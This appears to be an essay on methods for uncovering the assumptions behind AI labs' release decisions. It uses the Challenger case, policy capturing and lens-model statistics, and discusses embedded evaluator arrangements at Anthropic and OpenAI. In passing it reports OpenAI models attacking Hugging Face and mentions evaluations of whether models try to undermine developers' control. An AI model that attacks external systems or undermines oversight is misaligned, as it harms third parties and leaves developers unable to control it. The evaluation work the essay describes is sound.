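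Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose her NASA case because it looked like organisational misconduct. She checked the three most controversial of the apparent rule violations against NASA's procedures and discovered, in the thirteenth month of her research, that all three had followed the rules.

One misunderstanding concerned the word "waive". NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage in 1985, and a manager had waived it before each later flight. Members of the commission thought this meant he had ignored it. But at NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done the review and allowed an exception.

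The phrase "acceptable risk" caused similar trouble. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find it in engineering charts for the boosters, and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. But the commission had examined only those charts. Vaughan found the same phrase in charts for other parts of the shuttle, and then found a document from before the first flight that explained it. Engineers had to judge whether the risks that remained after all their precautions were acceptable, and the phrase showed that they had followed this procedure.

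An analyst who finds the phrase "acceptable risk" in the record of one AI launch should check the records of unrelated launches before treating it as a sign of recklessness, because it may be standard wording. If it is, the judgement could still be a bad one, but the analyst would have something different to explain.

Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters in order, from 1977 to 1985. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. She found that engineers repeatedly noticed damage after a flight, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, that decision became a precedent for accepting similar or greater damage.

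Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who opposed the final launch had produced many of the earlier analyses, and until that night they had agreed with managers that the boosters were an acceptable risk. Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She still thought schedule and cost pressures were important, because they had shaped what both engineers and managers regarded as a normal compromise.

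The records also showed how doubts disappeared as information moved upwards. Reviews before each flight began with thick packages of charts and arguments that could last all day. By the time an assessment reached the most senior review, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Similarly, a senior AI lab executive who approves a one-page summary may never see the two testers' objections.

Vaughan's explanation of the commission's errors shows the risk of working from documents that other people selected. The commission had three months and searched its database by keyword, which separated statements from their context. It heard testimony from the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch, but not from the other eight who took part in the discussion. Leaked emails and trial exhibits can mislead in the same way, because someone has usually chosen them for what they seem to prove.

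She could not rely on documents alone. In 1992, once she understood the technology and the sequence of decisions, she interviewed the five main managers for four to eight hours each. She also sent her draft to her interviewees. Their criticisms were mostly minor, but Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint points to a real risk in using culture to explain decisions. Even if a culture made a decision seem normal, people may still have been able to decide differently.

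### Are AI labs normalising deviance?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the conditions for this process exist at AI labs. They draw on the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to identify four mechanisms. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success creates false assurance. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Outside oversight loses its independence.

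The argument is plausible, and some of what it describes is publicly visible. Labs write and enforce most of the policies that are supposed to constrain them, and several safety researchers have left complaining that their employers put products first. But Barkett and colleagues used no internal records, so they are in roughly the position Vaughan was in before she consulted the archive. Their claim that people who urge caution at AI labs now have to prove their case is about what happens in meetings. The works they cite for it include a 2014 book and a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, neither of which can show how a lab makes launch decisions today.

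They also cite OpenAI's August 2026 report on its models' attack on Hugging Face as evidence that false assurance is no longer hypothetical. The attack shows that OpenAI's precautions failed. To show false assurance, an analyst would also need evidence from before the attack that staff trusted those precautions because earlier tests had ended without trouble. Quotations from earlier risk assessments in a lab's incident report are therefore better evidence of false assurance than statements about what the company now realises.

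Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the same evidence could come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest comparing successive versions of labs' safety policies. If labs are learning, changes should follow new safety information, but if they are normalising deviance, changes should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive.

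Anthropic's scaling policy shows how hard it would be to apply this distinction to a single company. Version 3.0 changed a commitment to delay so that it depends on competitors, which fits normalisation, but it also introduced regular risk reports, which fits learning. Anthropic publicly explained why it made the commitment conditional, whereas NASA's engineers didn't think they had lowered their standards. The change may be unwise, but it isn't clearly the process that Vaughan described.

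Records of ordinary launches would be better evidence. Suppose that in March the invented lab's reviewers describe changes to the wrong files as a fault to investigate before release. In June they call the problem a known issue to monitor, and by September nobody mentions it, although it hasn't become less frequent and there is no new evidence that it is harmless. That would be good evidence of normalisation. But if the lab had shown in the meantime that customers could easily restore every file, the same shift in wording might reflect learning.

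### Records that expose assumptions beforehand

Most decision records reveal assumptions only by accident, but in some formats people write down their assumptions before they know the result.

Software teams use architecture decision records to document technical choices that would be hard to reverse. A typical record is about a page long and describes the situation, the decision and its expected consequences. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and keeps the old one, so readers can see what the team believed at the time. The basic format doesn't require a list of assumptions, but a team can easily add one.

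**Assumption-based planning**, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, starts from an existing plan. Planners look for assumptions that are load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the plan's life). They then choose warning signs to watch for, actions that would make each assumption more likely to hold, and preparations in case it doesn't. For the Thursday release, the assumption that customers can restore their files is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A customer asking for help to recover a file would be a warning sign, and the lab could prepare by saving copies of files before the update changes them.

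In a **premortem**, which Gary Klein described in 2007, a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member explains why. Before the Thursday release, the manager might say, "It's three weeks from now and this update has been a disaster. Write down what happened." Someone who wouldn't openly oppose the release may be willing to write that a customer lost a year of work. Barkett and colleagues recommend premortems because imagining the decisions that led to failure should force people to state how much risk they are tolerating. They offer no data on whether this works at AI labs. The team also still has to decide which of the possible causes it lists are ones it had assumed wouldn't happen.

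In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a **Personal Understanding Statement** for decisions about advanced AI. They worry that managers under time pressure will approve safety documents they don't understand, especially if AI systems wrote them. The person responsible for a decision would therefore have to claim in writing, "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", and support the claim.

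The statement covers the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the decision-maker faces this decision rather than another. The decision-maker says which parts they can explain themselves and which they are trusting someone else on, and why that trust is justified. Tests check these claims. For example, a colleague may change one fact and ask the decision-maker to predict the consequences, or plant an error for them to find.

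The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they understand something and whether their decision depends on understanding it. The Thursday manager may not know how the monitoring software sorts complaints, which is harmless if the decision depends only on the results. If the manager doesn't know why the update changes extra files, and the decision depends on knowing, the manager has to find out, justify relying on someone who does know, or not make the decision.

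The evidence for the method is thin. Four people tried it over 12 weeks, with help from a research leader and the method's developer. They played roles at an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of understanding, but nobody took the tests. Each person wrote about only one of the four parts, so nobody completed a whole statement.

The example in their paper shows that the register is promising but hard to comply with. The team member who wrote about the safety argument listed three gaps, including how well the controls on the coding agent performed, and marked the decision as dependent on all three. Under the method's rule, the decision-maker should have resolved those gaps or justified relying on others before deciding, but the statement still includes a claim to understand enough to continue the investment.

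The same person felt uneasy because the safety argument looked so complete. Barrett and colleagues treat such unease as a reason to look for what they call pathological coherence, where a document seems convincing because someone has left out awkward facts or played down disagreement. They report finding none.

The exercise had some useful results. Barrett and colleagues report that writing the statements made team members acknowledge gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped to build the safety argument. While building that argument, the team had also replaced its original question, whether to deploy the agent, with the more modest one of whether to keep investing in controls. But these were the judgements of people developing the method, and managers at a real lab would have deadlines to meet and reputations to protect.

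### A record for the Thursday release

The Thursday manager could combine the most useful parts of these formats on one page. In this example, they fill it in at eleven, an hour before the release.

| Entry | What the manager writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release at noon with three days of extra monitoring |
| Options rejected | Wait a week to measure the fault. Release to a few customers first |
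| Evidence | All formal tests passed. Two of six testers say the update sometimes changes the wrong files. Nobody knows how often |
| What must be true | The fault affects fewer than one task in fifty. Serious damage shows up within three days. Customers can restore their files |
| Weakest assumption | Customers can restore their files. Nobody has checked |
| What would change the decision | Before noon: evidence that many customers have no backups. After release: any report of a file that a customer can't recover |
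| What I don't understand | Why the update changes extra files. The decision depends on this |
| Influence of the competitor | Its launch makes a week's delay more costly. Without it, I would probably wait |
| Objections | Both testers would wait. Their own words are attached |

Unlike the original one-line record, this version shows the manager what to check before noon, for example by asking the support team how many customers keep backups. It also makes the release harder to defend, because the manager has written that the decision depends on something they don't understand.

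That is also why a manager might not fill it in honestly. If the manager expects a regulator or a journalist to read the page, they will probably cut the entry about the competitor first. After a few months, people may also start copying the previous release's answers. An analyst should therefore compare several of these records and check when the manager last edited each one. A page finished at two in the afternoon shows how the manager wanted to explain the release, but it is much weaker evidence of what they were thinking before noon.

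## How can you test whether an assumption really guides choices?

An analyst can infer assumptions from interviews, observation and decision records, but can also invent an assumption to fit almost any choice. If the Thursday manager ships the update, the analyst can say the manager puts the lab's commercial position first. The analyst can say the same if the manager waits, because a faulty update would have hurt the lab's reputation. Since this explanation fits both decisions, it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

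It is better to start with several explanations and look for something that would differ depending on which one was true.

### Four explanations of one release

| Explanation | What happened on Thursday | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit assumption | The manager took it for granted that a worry without a figure can't delay a release | The manager also dismisses such worries in quiet weeks, when waiting would cost little |
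| Conscious trade-off | The manager thought the testers might be right, and accepted the risk to avoid a delay | Messages from before the release weigh the risk against the delay, and the manager waits when a delay is cheap |
| Constraint | An executive had promised a customer the date, and the manager couldn't move it | Other managers ship under the same promise, and this one waits when free to choose |
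| Plain mistake | The manager thought the testers were describing last week's version | On learning the facts, the manager says at once that they would have waited, and next time they do |

To check whether the decision was constrained, the investigator should find out whether anyone in the meeting had the authority to say no. The manager told the interviewer that a fault in one task out of fifty would have stopped the release, which, if true, suggests that they had a choice.

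Unlike a mistake made on one occasion, an assumption carries over from one decision to the next. If a manager always relies on customers having backups, that is an assumption, even if it is false.

A conscious trade-off can also rest on an unstated assumption, such as the belief that three days of monitoring will catch any trouble. The manager might then wait if a delay had fewer drawbacks, or if someone showed them that monitoring had missed earlier faults.

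### How might a whole company choose?

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on reducing risks from advanced AI, compares explanations for a company's safety choices. It describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same beliefs and values as someone worried about safety but is under pressure, perhaps from a competitor a year behind. Another kind of developer cares less about the risks but agrees to what safety-minded staff want, up to a limit on how much it will give up. Both would tend to adopt the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost.

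A company trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees would choose differently. According to Redwood Research, it would care much less about a measure's effect on safety than about how easily people can understand and verify the measure, and who happens to like it.

Suppose the invented lab can take only one of two measures. An engineer could set up backups of customers' files in two days, which would undo most of the damage from the update, but nobody outside the lab would notice. A new advisory board would take months to set up and do little to protect the files, but would look good in a system card. If the lab chose the board, outside pressure would be the better explanation.

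The rushed developer and the reluctant one are harder to tell apart, since both may adopt the same measures. But if the competitor fell far behind, the rushed developer should slow down, while the reluctant one would have no new reason to unless its staff pushed harder.

Strong new evidence of danger could also help show which assumption guides a company, since it should change the company's choices more if it underestimates the risk than if it puts commercial success first. Redwood Research expects AI companies to make both efficient and inefficient trade-offs. Its essay is an argument, not a study of actual decisions, so an analyst should treat these explanations as hypotheses.

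### Inferring weights from judgements

Policy capturing is a statistical way to work out how heavily a person weighs each factor, based on their judgements of many cases. "Policy" here means a personal rule of judgement and not a document. The investigator describes each case using the same few factors, or cues, and the person rates it. A regression then finds the weighted sum that comes closest to the ratings:

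predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is the value of a cue, such as 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they failed. Its weight b is how many points the predicted rating changes when that cue rises by one and the others stay the same. The starting value b₀ is the predicted rating when every cue is 0. The usual method is to choose the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings.

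The weights describe a pattern in the person's judgements, not the steps in their thinking. A weight of 25 for a rival's launch doesn't mean the manager consciously added 25 points.

In this invented example, the manager reads eight versions of the release decision and rates, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to launch in each. The versions cover every combination of three cues: whether the formal tests passed (E), whether the testers were satisfied (T), and whether a rival had just launched (D).

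| Tests passed (E) | Testers content (T) | Rival launched (D) | Willingness to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 95 |

The effect of each cue is the average rating when it is 1 minus the average when it is 0:

- Tests: (60 + 85 + 70 + 95) / 4 − (10 + 35 + 20 + 45) / 4 = 77.5 − 27.5 = 50
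- Testers: (20 + 45 + 70 + 95) / 4 − (10 + 35 + 60 + 85) / 4 = 57.5 − 47.5 = 10
- Rival: (35 + 45 + 85 + 95) / 4 − (10 + 20 + 60 + 70) / 4 = 65 − 40 = 25

These effects are also the regression weights, because the eight cases are balanced. The manager's rule is therefore 10 + 50E + 10T + 25D. The effects add up to 85, so dividing each by 85 gives its share. The investigator then asks the manager to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one counted.

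| Cue | Captured weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 59% | 45% |
| Testers | 12% | 45% |
| Rival | 29% | 10% |

The manager believes that the testers count as much as the tests, but they count for about a fifth as much.

Suppose the manager launches any update they rate at 70 or above. The Thursday update has passed its tests, its testers are uneasy, and a rival has just launched. The manager rates it 85 and launches it. Without the rival's launch, the manager would rate it 60 and wait. A rival's launch can therefore change the decision even though it counts only half as much as the tests.

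If the manager followed the stated weights, about 38 of the same 85 points would go to the tests, 38 to the testers and 8.5 to the rival. The Thursday update would then get about 57, so the manager would wait. In the other seven versions, both sets of weights lead to the same decision, so an outsider might watch many releases without seeing one that reveals the difference.

The percentages also depend on which cases you include. If updates that fail their tests never reach the manager, the tests can't explain any difference between the manager's real decisions. Among updates that pass, the rival accounts for 25 of the remaining 35 points, or 71%.

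### Noise, repetition and interactions

Real people don't always give the same case the same rating. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) divide the variation in a person's judgements into a systematic part, which follows the cues, and an unsystematic part, which doesn't. The eight ratings above follow a formula exactly, so they have no unsystematic part.

Suppose instead that each rating typically varies by about 10 points (its standard deviation). Each effect is the difference between two averages of four ratings, so its standard error is 10 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 7. The testers' effect of 10 would be hard to distinguish from zero. If the manager rated the whole set four times, the standard error would fall to about 3.5. The investigator should spread the sessions over several days and change the order and minor details, so that the manager doesn't repeat earlier answers from memory.

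Repetition also shows whether the manager has a consistent rule. If they rate the Thursday update 85 on Monday and 60 on Friday, the analyst should hesitate to attribute either decision to a fixed assumption.

The effect of one cue may also depend on another, which is called an interaction. Suppose the manager had given these ratings to updates that passed their tests, and ratings exactly 50 points lower to those that failed:

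| | No rival launch | Rival launched |
|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 60 | 95 |
| Testers content | 80 | 95 |

The average effects are still 50, 10 and 25, so the captured weights are the same as before. But the testers' opinion is now worth 20 points in a quiet week and nothing once a rival has launched. With only one rating of each case, the analyst couldn't tell this pattern from noise.

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) looked for such patterns in the judgments of two stockbrokers. One broker chose the 11 factors he considered the minimum for recommending a stock. Combining two levels of each factor, such as high or low dividends, would have produced 2,048 imaginary companies. Slovic used a balanced selection of 128, assuming that complicated interactions between factors would be negligible. Each broker took about ten hours, spread over three weeks.

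The broker who chose the factors had given an elaborate reason for each, but only six had a statistically significant effect on their own. Interactions made up 27% of the total effects on his ratings and 19% of those on his colleague's. Slovic then showed the first broker graphs of some interactions and asked him to explain them. For example, the broker treated heavy trading as a good sign when a stock's price was rising but a bad one when the price was falling, because then it meant everyone was selling. A lab investigator could likewise find a pattern in the manager's ratings and then ask the manager about it.

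How self-aware someone looks can depend on how an analyst calculates the weights. The shares in the eight-case example would be 78%, 3% and 19% if they measured how much of the variation in ratings each cue explains, because this calculation squares the effects. Slovic found that a measure of this kind was far from both brokers' stated weights, while the simpler measure closely matched one broker's.

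### Checking a rule against the world

The captured weights show what influences the manager, but not whether it should. The lens model, developed from the work of psychologist Egon Brunswik, adds a second regression that predicts the real outcome from the same cues. For software updates, the outcome might be how many customer files each past release damaged.

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, gives the equation that connects the two regressions:

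rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the correlation between the person's judgements and the real outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcomes, and Rₛ how well they predict the judgements. G measures how closely the two sets of predictions match, and C does the same for what the regressions leave unexplained.

Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.9, G is 0.5 and C is zero. Accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the manager changed their weights to match the world perfectly (G = 1), accuracy would double to 0.54. If they also applied those weights with perfect consistency (Rₛ = 1), it would rise only to 0.6, because no weighted sum of these cues can do better.

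Checking how well the available information predicts the outcome helps to separate poor judgement from poor information. Harries describes a study in which doctors in Illinois, Nebraska and Virginia differed in how accurately they judged whether patients had pneumonia. The available information was a weaker guide to the disease in Illinois than in the other two states, so the doctors there faced a harder task.

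At a lab, the second regression could show whether testers' unease had predicted damage, and so whether a weight of 12% was too low. But labs have few major releases to learn from, and they don't find out whether the updates they held back would have been harmless.

### How well do people know their own weights?

Harries concludes that people have, on average, moderate knowledge of how much weight they give each piece of information when making a judgment. In a 1971 review of the early research, Slovic and Lichtenstein noted that people tend to overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate that of a few major ones. In a 1970 study that Harries cites, students were given four pieces of information for judging nations. Of these students, 98% said they had used all four, but only 26% had.

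Results vary with the task. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had students judge potential roommates. Harries's figures for this study show that stated and captured weights matched better when the roommates' characteristics were correlated as they are in real life than when they varied independently. The eight-case example also varies its cues independently, so it may make a manager look less self-aware than they are at work.

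*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests that doctors may know what information they attend to, rather than what influences them. To test whether people know how they weigh information but can't put it into numbers, researchers asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policies from descriptions of theirs and other doctors'. The doctors were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than those the researchers had inferred from their decisions. In a second experiment, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before prescribing. The importance they gave each item resembled how often they looked at it, but not how much it affected their decisions.

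A launch manager might therefore read every tester's note and sincerely say that the notes matter a great deal, even though the manager would have made the same decisions without them. An observer who saw the manager reading the notes could also wrongly conclude that they influenced the decisions.

Morris and colleagues object that many older studies misjudged people by assuming that everyone adds up all the factors. In their own experiments, only 40% of participants did so, while the rest used shortcuts such as choosing by a single feature. Participants knew how they weighted the factors better than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

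Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that these studies compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one from their judgements and one from their description of it, and that either can go wrong. The manager who gave the testers 45 points may have misjudged their own behaviour or been saying how much testers *ought* to count.

These studies involved stockbrokers, doctors, students and online volunteers, none of whom were deciding whether to release an AI model. The studies show how to test a manager's self-knowledge, but they are weak evidence of what the results would be.

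### Separating beliefs from values

One of Harries's studies suggests that it is also useful to measure people's judgments of risk separately from their decisions. She had 36 doctors rate 100 imaginary patients' risk of heart disease and say how likely they would be to prescribe a drug for it. The doctors agreed more about the risk than about the treatment. They prescribed only to patients they considered high-risk, but some withheld the drug from certain high-risk patients because of other factors, such as smoking.

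A lab manager could rate each update twice, once for the chance of serious harm and once for willingness to launch. If a rival's launch raises the manager's willingness but leaves the harm estimate unchanged, the manager is probably accepting the same risk for a greater benefit. If the harm estimate also falls, the manager may be talking themselves into a convenient belief, since a rival's launch can't make the lab's own update safer.

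The two ratings can also show whether managers who disagree about a release disagree about how dangerous it is or about how much risk is worth taking.

### Do imaginary cases tell us about real ones?

The manager's choices about the eight descriptions have no real consequences, as with the folders in the think-aloud exercise. The descriptions also mention the rival every time, whereas at work the manager might not think about it. The manager may also guess what the investigator is interested in and deliberately ignore the rival.

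The brokers told Slovic that they could picture real companies as they read, which suggests that the cases were realistic but not that the brokers would have invested the same way. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, people's reports were less accurate for films than for homes. Real consequences may help to explain this difference, because participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked, but films and homes differ in many other ways.

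The investigator can make the test's purpose less obvious by adding other details, such as the size of the update or the day of the week. They could also apply the regression to past releases instead of invented ones, but the cues in real decisions often occur together. If every rival launch fell near the end of a sales quarter, the investigator could not tell from the data which of the two had influenced the manager.

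### Forecasting the next decision

The most direct check is to predict a decision that nobody has made yet. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) shows why this matters. In the study, 239 people chose one home from each of 14 sets of three imaginary homes, then said how much each of six features had counted. A day or two later, they chose from new sets.

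| | Captured weights | Stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the first session | 93% correct | 82% correct |
| Choices in the second session | 84% correct | 82% correct |

Both columns use weights from the first session. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The captured weights looked much better when Cash and Oppenheimer tested them on the choices they came from, but that advantage almost disappeared with new choices. An analyst who fits an explanation to a lab's past releases should expect a similar drop when using it to predict new ones.

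At the lab, the investigator writes the assumption down as a forecast before the next review, together with the forecast from a rival explanation. For example:

- **Captured weights:** if the tests pass, a rival has launched in the past week and a tester objects without a figure, the manager will release on schedule.
- **Stated weights:** in the same situation, the manager will wait.

The forecast needs a date and a definition of "on schedule", and a colleague should keep a copy. The manager shouldn't see the forecast, because they might decide differently to prove it wrong.

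A correct forecast may be weak evidence for an explanation. If the manager releases nine out of ten updates on time, anyone who always predicts an on-time release will be right 90% of the time without understanding the manager's decisions. The informative decisions are those for which the explanations predict different choices.

Suppose the captured weights imply a 90% chance of release in such a week, and the stated weights imply a 30% chance. One release would favour the captured weights by 90% to 30%, or three to one. If the decisions were independent, three releases in a row would favour them by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to one. A single delay would favour the stated weights by 70% to 10%, or seven to one.

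When a forecast fails, the analyst will be tempted to add an exception, such as the manager's worry about bad press that week. The exception may be correct, but the decision that prompted it can't count as evidence for it. To test the exception, the analyst has to write a new forecast and wait for another decision.

Outsiders can do this too, but they usually see a company's decisions without the objections behind them. So they have to base their forecasts on things they can observe, such as whether a competitor has just launched or a regulator has opened an inquiry.

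### Using methods with different weaknesses

Triangulation means checking a finding against sources or methods whose errors differ. An interview with the Thursday manager may match the manager's written reason for the release, but the manager may have wanted to present the decision in the same light both times. Messages the testers wrote on Wednesday would be a better check, because the manager had no control over them.

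The manager could also play down the rival in both the interview and the eight cases, but would find that harder to do across a year of real release dates. If the dates follow competitors' launches while the manager's answers give the rival almost no weight, the manager may be hiding the influence or may not have noticed it, as people in laboratory studies often don't. Or an executive may bring the dates forward whenever a competitor launches, in which case the manager's answers could be accurate.

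Emails about who set each date would help distinguish these explanations. An analyst who averaged the results and reported that the rival mattered "somewhat" to the manager would miss all of them. Vaughan's work on Challenger shows that several documents can support the wrong explanation if analysts misread them all in the same way.

### Whose assumption is it?

If an executive is moving the dates, the analyst has been testing the wrong person. Even managers who seem alike may follow different rules. In Slovic's study, one broker recruited the other because he thought their approaches were similar, but their ratings of the 128 companies correlated at only 0.32. Harries found that doctors' descriptions of how they decided were more alike than their actual decisions, so a lab's managers may all describe the same approach and still use different ones.

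The analyst should therefore work out each person's weights before drawing conclusions about the group. If a rival's launch adds 50 points to one manager's ratings and nothing to another's, the average of 25 describes neither manager.

The three days of monitoring were an assumption that perhaps nobody at the lab had considered. A lab can even act on an assumption that everyone involved rejects. Suppose the testers' report form has a box for the failure rate but no space for a general worry, and testers leave the box empty when they have no figure. The product manager, who would take a worry seriously, sees an empty box and recommends release. The executive approves because the product manager saw no problem. The lab has then acted as if unmeasured worries don't matter, even though everyone involved may believe they do.

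To test whether the form is the cause, the lab could add a space for worries and change nothing else. If the same people begin to delay some releases, the old form left out information they would have used. If they read the worries and still release everything, the cause is probably the people themselves or pressure from their superiors.

Silence can produce a similar result. If most people in a launch review would privately prefer to wait but nobody objects, the lab acts as if waiting weren't worthwhile. A private vote before the discussion would help reveal that preference.

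A finding that "the lab ignores unmeasured risks" might mean that one manager discounts them, that most managers do, or that the form leaves them out. The lab could respond by talking to the manager, changing how it trains managers, or redesigning the form, but a remedy for one cause may not fix the others.

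## Who can do this inside an AI lab, and will staff speak freely?

An investigator needs to read dated messages, attend meetings and question managers in private. Labs control nearly all this access unless a court or regulator forces them to grant it. Even with access, an investigator depends on staff who may have good reasons to say little.

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
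|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything, if executives agree | Low, because executives control its budget and careers | Usually none without approval |
| Reviewer under contract | Documents and answers that the lab chooses to share | Moderate, because the lab chooses the reviewer | Set by the contract |
| Evaluator placed inside the lab | Some internal systems and staff | Moderate, for the same reason | Varies from needing approval to publishing with limited redactions |
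| Regulator or court | Can compel documents and testimony | High, though lawyers in a lawsuit want to win | High, except for sealed material |
| Journalist or academic | Leaks and volunteers for journalists, and usually only what the lab permits for academics | High for journalists, lower for academics who need the lab's permission | High for journalists, often negotiated for academics |

So far, the public has learned more about executives' reasoning from people the labs didn't invite than from invited reviewers. Reporters saw the emails about monitoring at OpenAI, and Musk's lawyers questioned executives under oath. Invited reviewers have mostly studied models and the evidence about them.

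### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what a cooperative lab may share under contract. Anthropic gave a small METR team an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from the staff survey. METR also had the text of five passages Anthropic had removed from another public report and answers to more than two dozen questions, both from an earlier review.

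The survey questions were especially useful because their wording showed the answer scale that METR criticized. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The review began on 6 March, and METR discussed the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then published the review on 8 May. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. Anthropic did neither, although METR had concluded that the risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

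One published review can't show how Anthropic would have treated a more damaging one. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewer may soften a criticism to get the rest published. Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it had never been published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

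### What became of the September pledges?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". The two companies have since offered quite different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of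 its three tiers need approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and a bank can't make them leave. They also keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR can publish.

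OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests its models' alignment. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

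These terms leave little room for studying how people decide:

- **Interviews.** METR can talk to staff at Anthropic. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk to employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.
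- **Internal messages.** Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors has access to the company's Slack. METR's access at Anthropic may include some internal messages, but it is unclear whether it extends to those between executives.
- **Meetings.** The terms that Transluce lists for its work at OpenAI don't mention attending launch reviews, and it is unclear whether METR may attend them at Anthropic.

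Apollo's agreement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bars Apollo from publishing information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

That rule may keep gossip and honest mistakes out of a technical report, but it would exclude much of the evidence from a study of assumptions. Suppose the Thursday manager tells an assessor, "without the competitor's launch, I'd have waited." To use the remark, the assessor would need either confirmation from the lab or a dated message that supports it. Perhaps only the manager knows whether the remark is true, and the lab would rather not see it in print. A supporting message is hard to find without access to messages.

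Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but points out that none of them involves checking whether the company follows its own safety practices. The closest thing to a study of release decisions may come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks, with information on how test results inform those decisions.

Time could also be a problem. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) An AI agent could easily miss a meeting in which everyone avoided mentioning a competitor,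 even though it may find every message that does mention one.

### What keeps staff quiet

Nearly everyone at a lab has signed a confidentiality agreement. An engineer may not know whether it covers a remark such as "we never discuss moving the date", so the safest choice is to say nothing.

Many employees also own shares, and some stakes are worth millions of dollars. In 2024, journalists discovered that OpenAI's exit documents required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Even without such a threat, employees who own shares have a reason not to tell an investigator something that could lower the company's value.

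Loyalty may also keep staff from speaking freely. A tester might like their manager, believe in the lab's purpose, and worry that criticism will help a less careful competitor. People who work on safety may also fear losing influence. Someone who embarrasses an executive might keep their job but not hear about the next launch until it is over. Safety staff could sincerely conclude that they do more good by staying quiet and keeping their influence.

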